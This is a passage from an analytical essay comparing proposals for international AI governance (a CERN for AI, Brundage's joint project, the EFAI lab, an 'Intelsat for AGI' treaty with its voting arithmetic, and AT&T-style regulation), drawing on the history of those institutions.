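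The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), then called the International Center for Future Generations, first costed the idea in 2024, at €30–35 billion over three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, and some from licences and renting out computers. In a separate piece urging the Commission to think bigger, CFG suggests that the institute could sell the results of its applied research and use the income to fund more research or reduce the cost to taxpayers. It could also train large models like those already on the market, as long as it stayed focused on trustworthy AI. That may be hard, because an institute that depends on sales has a reason to favour what customers want now. The quarter set aside for fundamental research is meant to prevent that drift.

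### Brundage's version

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes something much larger. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to pool their work in one civilian project that would gradually become the world's leading AI developer. The project could have several sites. It would begin with a small coalition and proceed in four overlapping steps:

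1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Speed up safety research together, and agree on a plan for going beyond human-level AI.
3. Carry out that plan, combining computing power, staff and technical secrets.
4. Distribute the results around the world, mostly as weaker versions of the best models.

The main idea is that the partners secure their knowledge of how to build powerful AI before combining it, because otherwise a reckless group could steal all of it at once. Brundage describes today's data centres as either big and insecure or small and secure, and the first step is meant to produce some that are both big and secure. If it succeeded, removing a model's weights would require a visible series of decisions involving many people.

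In the second step, companies would try to break the safeguards on one another's models, which they seldom do now because they are competitors. Outside scientists would study the most capable models through restricted connections or on site, without receiving copies. The partners would also ask governments and the public how much risk to accept. Brundage's example is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in exchange for reaching the next level of capability.

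Like Aschenbrenner, Brundage argues that a long lead would leave time for caution, but hopes to bring at least some foreign rivals into the project. Another argument is that because advanced AI exposes everyone to risk, fairness requires that everyone share in the benefits and that neither a for-profit company nor a single government make the decisions alone.

A single leading project would concentrate power, and Brundage accepts that a badly designed one could make matters much worse. The proposed remedy is to keep the technology in one place but spread control of it widely. More parties would have to approve the highest-stakes decisions. Voting rules would have to stop a member with a secret project from delaying the others while it caught up. Some decisions might go to people chosen at random, who would have no company or country to favour. CERN offers little guidance here, since none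 of its members has ever had a comparable reason to sabotage it.

Brundage leaves many questions open, including which countries would take part, whether the project would be a government agency or a non-profit, whether it would start from scratch or build on existing companies, and whether it would replace other AI development or run beside it. He does not expect the project to replace private companies entirely and would have it use their strengths. For example, it would not try to make chips if companies made better ones. But by the third step the partners would be combining their most valuable secrets in one system or a few, and it is hard to see how OpenAI or Google DeepMind could remain separate developers.

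Brundage calls who may sell the results a key question, but admits to having run out of steam and leaves it to the reader. This omission is serious because the answer decides whether a company would join. An investor who has put billions into a lab will want to know what share of the project's income they would receive, and CERN has no rule for the project to copy because it never expected much income.

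### What seven governments launched in Paris

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an "open, world-class, non-profit AI research lab".

The first stage has more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. These partners include the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. For comparison, CFG noted in early 2025 that OpenAI was building clusters with more than 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

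EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It does not yet legally exist. Its founders have chosen to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which three or more EU countries can form with the Commission's approval, and the Commission has promised to speed up the process.

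Of the four ideas that share the CERN name, EFAI is closest to the idea of a European competitor. Its founders talk about technological sovereignty, keeping talent in Europe and creating a new generation of start-ups. Telecompaper describes a lab for frontier models that would reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. But the Élysée promises work "beyond large language models", on projects too long-term for venture capital and too demanding in computing power and engineering for a university. That sounds more like a bet that another kind of AI will overtake the leading labs' models than a direct challenge to those labs. The public computing time comes from the fourth idea, and nothing in the launch resembles a merger.

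EFAI has about a thirtieth of the money that CFG asked for, although the computing time may be additional. Unlike CERN, which governments fund, EFAI is getting most of its cash from companies, and AMD and Schwarz Digits both sell things that an AI laboratory buys. This need not corrupt the research, but the partners' rights, such as votes or early use of results, will probably affect the lab more than its non-profit status does.

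### Is there a machine to share?

CERN's members cooperated because an accelerator is expensive, is useless unless complete, and can serve physicists from every member country. Critics of a CERN for AI argue that frontier AI has no equivalent machine. Several companies already own data centres that can train frontier models, and governments can buy or rent as much or as little computing power as they need without founding an international organisation.

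European advocates can fairly reply that the United States also had its own accelerators in 1953, and that CERN existed because Europeans lacked them. The Élysée argues similarly for EFAI that no single European country or company can assemble enough computing power, capital, data and talent alone. CFG adds that the existing AI Factories are too small, because the EU caps its investment in each at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 top Nvidia chips. The comparison with CERN is therefore reasonably sound for a group of countries that are behind, although it is weaker because the members would not provide most of the money.

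This reason for pooling is much weaker for a global project that includes the leading companies, because they already have the machines. Brundage instead argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each work for only one developer at present, perhaps not the one with the most dangerous model, and that a joint project would put both where they were most needed. That is a good reason to cooperate if the dangers are as large as Brundage thinks. But CERN worked for a different reason, so its success is poor evidence that companies and governments would act on this one.

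### Publication and military work

A laboratory that followed CERN's publication rule would have to release its model weights, or at least explain how it made them. Disclosure would do little harm if the model were weak, but it would defeat the purpose of careful development if the model could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen.

Both detailed plans drop the openness rule for their most sensitive parts. Petropoulos and colleagues keep open collaboration for less sensitive programmes and move the rest to closed teams, with security that tightens as the models improve. Brundage would keep the weights secret but let the world know that the project exists, who can change a model's behaviour and how the safeguards work. He argues that too much secrecy would deprive the designers of outside criticism and make other countries suspect a race. He also wants whistleblowers to be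 able to expose any false claim by the project's leaders.

This is a better arrangement than the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, but it is hard to maintain. Brundage also suggests dividing technical secrets among different groups of staff, as Groves did, so that no single leaker could reveal everything. He concedes that too much of this division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. The project might also need the US National Security Agency to test its defences, which would do little to reassure the Chinese government, or even some European ones.

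EFAI has the opposite problem. Its founders have promised open science but also want technological sovereignty. If its researchers discovered a much better way to build AI and published it, the companies with the most computing power, which are mainly American and Chinese, would be best placed to use it. Europe might still gain from the training its researchers received and the start-ups they founded. It gained from the Web in roughly the same way, but has few large internet companies.

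CERN's ban on military work would be no easier to keep. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software can help defend or attack a network, and CFG lists stronger European security among the benefits of its plan. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts and has not decided how to handle it. One option is to exclude armed forces from the project and negotiate separate limits on their AI. Another is to let the project develop defensive tools and give them to every region. The second option would abandon the ban and require someone to decide which tools are defensive.

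### Joining late

Some safety advocates think a shared public laboratory is a distraction. In their view, the laboratory governments might actually fund would be a new one, two or three generations behind the leaders, and would give the leaders no reason to slow down. They think merging the existing companies, combined with a pause, would help, but they do not expect rival chief executives to agree. Even Mistral, the French AI company, would probably resist being merged into a consortium. These advocates believe AI safety lacks enforcement rather than research, and they would put their effort into a treaty with inspectors.

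CFG replies that the institution could succeed despite starting late. Shortly before Petropoulos and colleagues wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the leading American models with far fewer resources. They took this as a sign that newer training methods depended less on scale, and that research on reliability could influence the whole field. Their proposed institution could also be useful before it caught up, because hospitals and manufacturers need reliable AI more than they need the most capable model.

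The DeepSeek example supports only part of this. It showed that a newcomer could get close to the frontier cheaply, at least for a time, but catching up through newer methods does not in itself change how the leaders behave. To change their behavior, a public laboratory would have to discover safety techniques that the leaders wanted to adopt. This is possible, since a laboratory without the best model can still discover a useful technique, and publication would then be an advantage. But the researchers would need to test their techniques on models as capable as the ones they hoped to make safe, so the problem of access would remain.

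CERN's history shows that latecomers can succeed, but also that it can take decades. Its Proton Synchrotron was briefly the most powerful accelerator in the world, but American laboratories made most of the major discoveries for years afterwards. CERN found the W and Z particles in 1983, almost thirty years after its founding, and this work won it its first Nobel Prize for a discovery. Particle physicists could wait because the particles would not change in the meantime. A European AI laboratory that needed even five years to catch up might find that others had already settled the questions it was meant to influence.

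Brundage's version would begin with companies already at or near the frontier, so it avoids the problem of starting late, but those companies would have to agree to join. Brundage suggests that they might prefer a joint project to heavy regulation or nationalisation, and that chipmakers would gain customers whom export controls now put out of reach. Countries might join to reduce the cost of an arms race, to get access to the technology or to have a say. These motives are plausible, but they are weakest for the company or country that is ahead, which is the member the project would gain most from having. Brundage concedes that trust between the United States and China is very low or absent, and says that the main obstacle to serious support is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments.

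## Governments jointly own a commercial system: the Intelsat model

Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite organisation, had the detailed rules for dividing profits that CERN lacks. Its members invested money, paid to use the satellites, earned a return and voted in proportion to their stakes. An AI version would sell the services of a jointly owned AGI, with the United States as the largest owner and its allies as minority partners.

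### COMSAT, a private company with a public mission

In May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. American officials also hoped that a network serving poor countries would spread American culture and help keep those countries from turning communist. AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, was planning its own satellites, but most international calls ran between the United States and Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve anyone else.

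US officials disagreed about who should own the system. According to Forethought's report on Intelsat, the State Department wanted public ownership so that it could handle negotiations with foreign governments, and the Justice Department wanted it because a private owner might become a monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought this would be quicker to arrange. They settled on a private company under heavy public influence. In the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, Congress authorised a profit-making corporation, soon known as COMSAT, that would "not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government".

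The Act reserved half of COMSAT's shares for the telephone and telegraph companies, and no other shareholder could own more than 10 percent. These companies elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. The President supervised COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments. If the Secretary of State advised that a satellite link to a particular country was in the national interest, regulators had to begin proceedings to make COMSAT provide it.

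COMSAT ordered a satellite from Hughes Aircraft in April 1964, four months before any foreign government signed an agreement. In June it sold its first shares, ten million of them at $20 each, and investors ordered more shares than were on offer on the first day. The satellite, Early Bird, reached orbit in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. COMSAT made its first operating profit in the last quarter of 1967, according to its anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978). By 1978 the newest satellites carried 6,000 calls plus television, and the price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less.

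### What members paid and received

Two linked agreements opened for signature in Washington on August 20, 1964. Governments signed the first, and each government either signed the second itself or named a telecommunications body to sign it. COMSAT signed for the United States, the Postmaster General for Britain and a telephone company for Japan. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces both texts and lists each member's quota, the percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes.

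The agreements put the cost of building the system at $200 million, so Japan, with a quota of 2 percent, owed $4 million. No member had to pay more than its share of that estimate. If costs rose and a member declined to contribute more, the others could pay the extra amount for it and take over a corresponding part of its quota. Members had to hold a special conference before contributions could exceed $300 million.

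Everyone who used the satellites paid the same rate for each unit of capacity. The rate had to cover running costs, repay the capital and give investors a return. The repayments and the return went to the members in proportion to their quotas, so a member that used the satellites less than its quota implied made money from the heavier users. This is the main difference from CERN, whose members get no money back.

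Members wanted manufacturing contracts as well. COMSAT, which managed the system for them, had to buy the best equipment at the best price. When bids were equally good, it had to spread the work among members roughly by quota, a rule that still favoured American firms.

Intelsat members and their companies could use inventions from Intelsat contracts royalty-free, but only to make equipment for the Intelsat system. The agreement also excluded anything to do with launchers. These terms were narrower than the free access to "all inventions, technical data and information" that Forethought's report describes. A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also deliver a nuclear warhead, and no Western country except the United States had such rockets to offer. The United States could therefore share the satellites and keep the technology with the most military value. It is hard to think of a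 part of an AI system that could be similarly held back, because the same weights can be used to draft a contract or to look for flaws in an enemy's software.

### The voting rules of 1964

The quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States received 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 percent each, Canada 3.75 percent, Australia 2.75 percent and Japan 2 percent.

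Forethought's report gives the American share as 60.1 percent, which is probably a slip for 61.0. The nineteen quotas in the text published by the UK Foreign Office add up to exactly 100 only if the American one is 61. This small difference determines whether the United States had a permanent majority. Later members could together receive at most 17 percent, and every founder's quota shrank in proportion to make room for them, so each founder would keep at least 83 percent of its original quota. An American quota of 61 percent could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 percent, while one of 60.1 percent could fall to 49.9.

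The United States had enough votes to decide ordinary matters by itself, since these required only a simple majority. But it could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 points in addition to the largest member's votes.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed more than a simple majority, including the type of satellite, budgets, prices, launches, large contracts, the terms for new members and COMSAT's own fee. To pass, they needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member had. At the start, the largest member was the United States with 61 points, so the threshold was 73.5. All the other members together had only 39, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed 12.5 points from others. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least 4 points had to come from Europe.

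If the members could not agree within 60 days, the support the United States needed from other members fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 for some decisions on satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points. The United States had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, but it could outvote all the European members only if all three supported it.

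The lower requirement covered only the first satellites and the work needed for basic global coverage. Later improvements still needed 12.5 points. Europe could lose its power to block those decisions, because the 12.5-point requirement was fixed while Europe's quotas would shrink as countries joined. If newcomers had filled their whole 17 percent and all had seats or shared one, the United States could have got the 12.5 points from them without any European votes.

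In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The voting thresholds probably mattered mainly in bargaining, since each side knew what would happen if it came to a vote.

### The permanent agreements of 1973

Other governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement called for permanent arrangements by January 1970. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the second negotiation. The United States was willing to give up influence later in return for control while members chose the first satellites.

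The second negotiation began in 1969, but the new agreements took effect only in February 1973. The temporary rules stayed in force until then, so the United States kept its majority three years longer than planned. This is a general weakness of interim agreements, because the party that benefits from them has little reason to hurry.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. Votes on the board of governors also depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors.

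An important proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes they held. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed three other governors to help block a proposal that nearly everyone else supported. From 1973, a broad enough coalition could therefore outvote the United States, which had not been possible on any matter in 1964.

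The agreement also ended COMSAT's role as manager. COMSAT stayed on under contract for six more years, until February 1979, when international staff under a director general took over. Each government got one vote in a new assembly, which could amend the agreement by a two-thirds majority but otherwise had limited power over the business.

Members could now set up separate international satellite systems if they first consulted Intelsat about technical compatibility and possible "significant economic harm" to it. The assembly could only make a recommendation in response. Satellites used only for national security were exempt.

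### From treaty organisation to private company

Intelsat began to face competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed private American companies to compete with it. Fibre-optic cables then took over ordinary telephone calls between the places they connected.

Equal pricing made it hard for Intelsat to survive this competition. When it lowered prices on routes where it had competitors, the rule against price discrimination forced it to lower them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications*, a 1996 report by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, noted that many members thought both the duty to serve everyone at equal prices and Intelsat's intergovernmental structure made it harder to compete. The end of the Cold War had also removed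 much of the American political interest in the system.

Congress passed the ORBIT Act in 2000 to make the satellite market more competitive. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) explains that the Act called for Intelsat's full privatisation. Intelsat transferred its assets to a private successor on July 18, 2001, and its members received shares in the new company, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. A small treaty organisation remained to protect service to poorer countries.

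The United States had lost its voting majority almost thirty years earlier, but it still strongly influenced how Intelsat ended. Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) complained that the ORBIT Act let one country "impose its will" on 145 others over public ownership. Congress could do this because Intelsat needed access to the American market, which the Act threatened to restrict. An AGI project whose largest member also supplied most of its customers and data centres would have the same problem, whatever its voting rules.

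Intelsat's near-monopoly on international satellite communication lasted only a little over a decade, which is probably more worrying for an AGI project. That might be long enough if the most dangerous period in AI development is short. Otherwise, the project would need some way to survive or prevent competition, which Intelsat lacked.

### MacAskill and Hadshar's case

MacAskill and Hadshar base much of their argument on the fact that the United States didn't have to share. It had the technology, COMSAT could raise the money, and European governments had concluded they could not build a rival system. Congress nevertheless committed the country to a joint system before officials had consulted any ally or worked out how to run it.

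Sharing Intelsat with allies seems to have served American interests. Imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled the propaganda victory, and the network needed ground stations and radio frequencies that other governments controlled. The allies got technology they lacked and some say over how the system worked. On this view, a dominant country can gain from giving its partners limited power, even if it could manage without them.

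The history supports this, but the main American motive was specific to the Cold War. A joint satellite network was good publicity for the West in poor countries, where people could use it to watch television and make calls. A government that sees AGI mainly as a source of military or economic advantage may not care much about goodwill abroad. MacAskill and Hadshar offer other reasons for sharing AGI, chiefly access to allied researchers and chip suppliers. These are good reasons to give allies contracts and a share of the profits, but it is less clear that the United States would also have to give them votes.

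Their report also draws a lesson from how quickly Intelsat was set up. Congress passed the satellite act in August 1962, and governments signed the first agreements two years later. The Americans kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. European governments bargained as a bloc, which reduced the number of parties, and the negotiators left the hardest questions for the later, permanent agreements.

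A third lesson is that governments can steer the technology a joint project develops. AT&T's satellites would have flown at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so the network would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. The US government got Intelsat to use satellites that stay above one point on the equator. These worked with simpler stations, which suited both poor countries and the US military. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a joint AGI project could similarly promote safe and useful applications and prohibit dangerous ones.

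I put less weight on this lesson than on the others, because the choice of orbit determined for years what the satellites could do, and no single choice does that for a general-purpose model. For example, training that makes a model better at finding software flaws makes it useful to both attackers and defenders. One note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while promoting others such as forecasting, but says it is unclear whether this is technically feasible.

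### The differences they concede

MacAskill and Hadshar think an agreement on AGI could be easier to reach because its benefits would be much larger than those of satellite communications. They compare a satellite communications market of about $23 billion with an AI market of more than $600 billion, and expect AGI to be worth far more than either. An ally might therefore accept a very small share. But the leading country would also give up more with each percentage point it conceded.

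Forethought's 2025 report treats military uses as a greater concern. American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems. For AGI, the report suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would make secrets easier to protect, but it would exclude the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines advanced chip factories still need. Another option the report suggests is a small group of founders with full access to the technology and a larger group of members with less.

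A reader of the Forethought report objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that a project with many governments could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. The reply was that some spread might be good, because it would keep power from becoming too concentrated. The project could also require strict security from its contractors and share less than Intelsat did. Members with a stake in the project would have less reason to build their own frontier AI. That is plausible for countries far behind, but a country close to the frontier might join for the information and keep its own programme as insurance.

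Governments also had a stronger position in satellites than they have in AI. NASA and the Defense Department had developed much of the technology. Nobody was selling a regular commercial satellite service when Congress created COMSAT, so Congress could start a company without taking over anyone's business. An AGI project would have to deal with companies that already own the models and most of the chips, and whose shareholders expect to profit from them.

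### MacAskill's design of January 2026

MacAskill turned the analogy into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ends with a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" and warns that many of its details are probably wrong. Its main idea is to give other countries real influence over a few very important decisions and let the United States make the rest. This should make the project acceptable to Washington and keep it from becoming slow.

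The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that matter to producing advanced chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its presence might discourage China from joining. Taiwan and China could both join later. MacAskill admits that this group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks a wider one may not be feasible.

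Ownership would be divided as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States
- 15 percent for the other eight founders together
- 10 percent for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population
- 23 percent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals

A country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not trained very large models without permission and had not attacked a member. Its government would not need to join or invest. Besides its free share, the country could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Intelsat offered poor countries a service they wanted, but this plan would also cut off all AI-related trade with countries that refused its terms.

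The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the resulting models. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. Intelsat similarly bought its satellites from companies such as Hughes. Hughes did not sell a competing satellite service to the public, but an AI company that took the contract would be helping to build a model that could replace its own.

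Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model would need the project's approval and would have to accept inspections to check that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Smaller models would remain legal, and the project could change the threshold.

Like Aschenbrenner and Brundage, MacAskill wants a lead long enough to allow pauses. To gain that lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but would accept that in return for more control over its development, including the ability to stop. This is a considerable gamble, because the larger runs would come first and the members might later decide not to pause.

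| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share | 61% of votes, never below 50.6% | At most 40% of votes | 52% of equity |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority of votes | Same rule as for important decisions, except on procedure | Majority of votes |
| Important decisions | 12.5 points beyond the largest member's vote, or 8.5 on some after 60 days | Four governors with two-thirds of votes, or all governors but three | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
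| Who builds it | Contractors, with COMSAT as manager | Contractors, with COMSAT as manager until 1979 | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Separate systems | Members aim for a single global system | Allowed after consultation | Members stop frontier training elsewhere |

The arrangement would be temporary, as in 1964. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But in 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink before they negotiated again. AGI might enlarge that lead, and the United States would then have little reason to accept a 40 percent limit. The allies would therefore probably need to settle more of the permanent terms before AGI than the Europeans did before the first satellite.

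### Does the two-thirds rule restrain the United States?

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or settling what values the model should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The United States could meet the two-thirds voting requirement alone if companies and individuals bought the full 23 percent of equity available to them. Votes are proportional to equity, but these investors get no votes, so only the remaining 77 percent would count. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5 percent of the votes.

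| Who has votes | Equity with votes | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 points | 77.6% |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 points | 67.5% |
| Founders, countries in good standing and governments that buy all 23 points | 100 points | 52% |

If other governments bought just two of the 23 points, the American share would fall to 52 out of 79, or 65.8 percent, and the United States would need at least one partner. But the project would sell its shares in stages. Unless unsold shares counted in the total, the United States would start with at least 67.5 percent of the votes, even if governments later bought all the shares.

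The 10 percent for countries in good standing may also carry no votes in practice, because only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would get a seat on the board. Free shares may not count as investment, and even if they did, only India and China would come close to 1 percent. If these countries had no votes and companies bought the remaining shares, the United States would have 77.6 percent of the votes.

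MacAskill describes the United States as having 52 percent of the votes. That is true only if other governments buy all the shares on sale and the free shares carry votes, or if the project calculates the two-thirds threshold from all equity, including non-voting shares. The treaty would have to specify the second method, which would solve much of the problem because the United States would always need almost 15 more percentage points to reach two-thirds.

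On the less favourable readings, only the founders' consent stops the United States from making major decisions alone. This is still a substantial restraint, because the United States would need the agreement of five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a decision. New Zealand's agreement would count as much as Germany's, however little either had invested.

But the draft treaty leaves out this requirement. Major decisions need only two-thirds of the vote, and these include choosing the AI company, deploying a model, releasing weights, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty itself. With 67.5 percent of the vote, the United States could amend the treaty without any other member's support. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the proposal. It would still matter a great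 deal if governments used the draft, because only the treaty would bind them.

The list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run. A policy for making models more powerful safely would need two-thirds of the votes, but a decision that the policy did not settle would presumably be an ordinary one, which the United States could make alone. MacAskill's plan also includes shutdown switches and divided weights as physical safeguards, but the draft treaty includes neither.

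The 1964 agreement handled this better by setting the threshold for important votes 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's vote, so the United States could not win one alone, however the shares were redistributed. MacAskill could adopt the same formula. If the United States held 52 percent, the threshold would be 64.5 percent, a little less than two-thirds of all equity, and Washington would probably find it no harder to accept.

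### Why anyone would agree to it

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to accept partners. The partners would share the cost, and foreign researchers might be more willing to work on a project that did not leave one country dominant. Allies could promise the project first access to advanced chips and refuse to supply countries outside the agreement. Some American researchers might accept strict security more readily in an international project than in a national one.

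He adds that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus when they did not want to depend on American aircraft makers. He recommends that a group of democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, much as the Europeans bargained together over Intelsat. An important difference is that in 1962 Congress had already committed the United States to a joint system.

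The allies' main reason to join is that they might otherwise have no control over AGI. This could persuade them to accept a minority share, but it would not make them trust the majority owner. A government that feared American domination would want the founders' veto written into the treaty and some assurance that the United States could not seize the data centres on US territory.

The strength of these reasons depends on what American leaders expect. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing costs is one of the better arguments for the project. If they expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, they might accept much larger costs, and allies might make more extreme threats. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur.

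He tentatively prefers such a project to a purely American one, a UN-led one or regulated private companies. His main worries are that it might be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate power, especially compared with well-regulated companies. He has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may do more to make AI follow human intentions. Forethought published the work in case a sudden political change creates demand for it, and does not currently plan to develop it further.

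## Private companies serve everyone under public rules: the telephone model

MacAskill treats the well-regulated private company as a serious alternative to an international project, and the model has a long American precedent. For much of the twentieth century, the Bell System, the group of companies led by AT&T, provided most of the country's telephone service. Shareholders owned it, customers paid for it and its own managers ran it, but public commissions controlled its prices and the law required it to serve anyone who could pay. In an AI version, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would remain privately owned, and regulators would oversee how they treat their customers.

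### How the United States governed AT&T

Thousands of small telephone companies opened after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in the 1890s. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, it promised to connect them and to stop buying competitors without approval. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, argued that the telephone worked best as a single system and accepted regulation in return for running it. Congress largely agreed and in 1921 let telephone companies merge if regulators approved.

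Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly, because one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Electricity companies made a similar bargain. Lesser and McCormick (2026) describe how each local utility got a territory to itself and in exchange had to serve every customer there on reasonable terms.

The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate calls under a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while state commissions continued to regulate local service. The Act required telephone companies to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable prices that they filed publicly with the FCC. They could not discriminate unreasonably between customers, and they had to connect with other carriers when the FCC ordered it.

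Regulators controlled prices by limiting what a company could earn:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

A company with $3 billion in yearly costs, $10 billion invested and an allowed return of 8 percent could therefore collect $3.8 billion a year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described a flaw in this formula in 1962. If the allowed return is higher than the company's cost of raising money, the company profits by building more than it needs.

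These rules worked less well where Bell was its own supplier. Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, another part of the group, and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. The FCC did not end the general ban on outside devices until 1968.

| Tool | For AT&T | Equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Provide service on reasonable request | Sell access to its models to any lawful customer |
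| Published prices | File price schedules with the FCC | Post all prices and discounts |
| Price control | Earn no more than costs plus a set return | Get a regulator's approval for the price of access |
| Interconnection | Connect other carriers and, later, outside equipment | Let customers combine models and switch between them |
| Licensing | License existing patents free from 1956 | License patents or teach particular techniques |
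| Separation | Give up the local networks in 1984 | Split cloud, model and application businesses |

### The 1956 decree and later invention

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on the group's research arm, Bell Labs, lobbied to keep Bell whole and largely succeeded. Under the settlement of January 1956, Bell kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge. These made up 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force.

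*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses the decree to measure what happens when a dominant company loses control of its patents. It compares 4,533 of the patents Bell had obtained before the lawsuit began with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year, technical field and number of citations up to 1949. New patents have to cite the earlier ones they build on, so the study measures later invention by counting citations from other companies.

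Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate. The Bell patents began to receive more citations in 1955, after Bell had offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. In those years each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies. The researchers estimate that it would have received 0.115 without the decree, so the decree raised citations by about 17 percent. Individual inventors and small, young companies increased their citations by 32 percent, and everyone else by about 6 percent.

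Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had licensing agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree. Their citations of Bell's patents did not rise, so it is unlikely that Bell's fields were simply becoming more popular. Bell cited its own patents slightly less, but not by enough to cancel the increase in citations from other companies.

The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in the published version of the study and found that the increase lasted. A newcomer in electronics could use Bell's inventions and sell to anyone. Free technology was of little use to newcomers in telephone equipment, because the main customer was Bell, which bought from itself.

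A patent order would probably do less in AI, because developers protect much of their advantage through secrecy. A patent licence would not include model weights or unpublished training methods. Bell's American licensees also received technical assistance, so the closest equivalent would be an order to teach competitors particular techniques. A regulator could start with methods for testing models and making them reliable, which are safer to spread than methods for making them more capable.

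### The break-up of 1984

The Justice Department sued Bell again in 1974, when the company had about a million employees. It accused Bell of using its local networks, which reached more than 85 percent of customers, to shut out competing long-distance companies and equipment makers. Bell settled in January 1982. On January 1, 1984, it gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies. These had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

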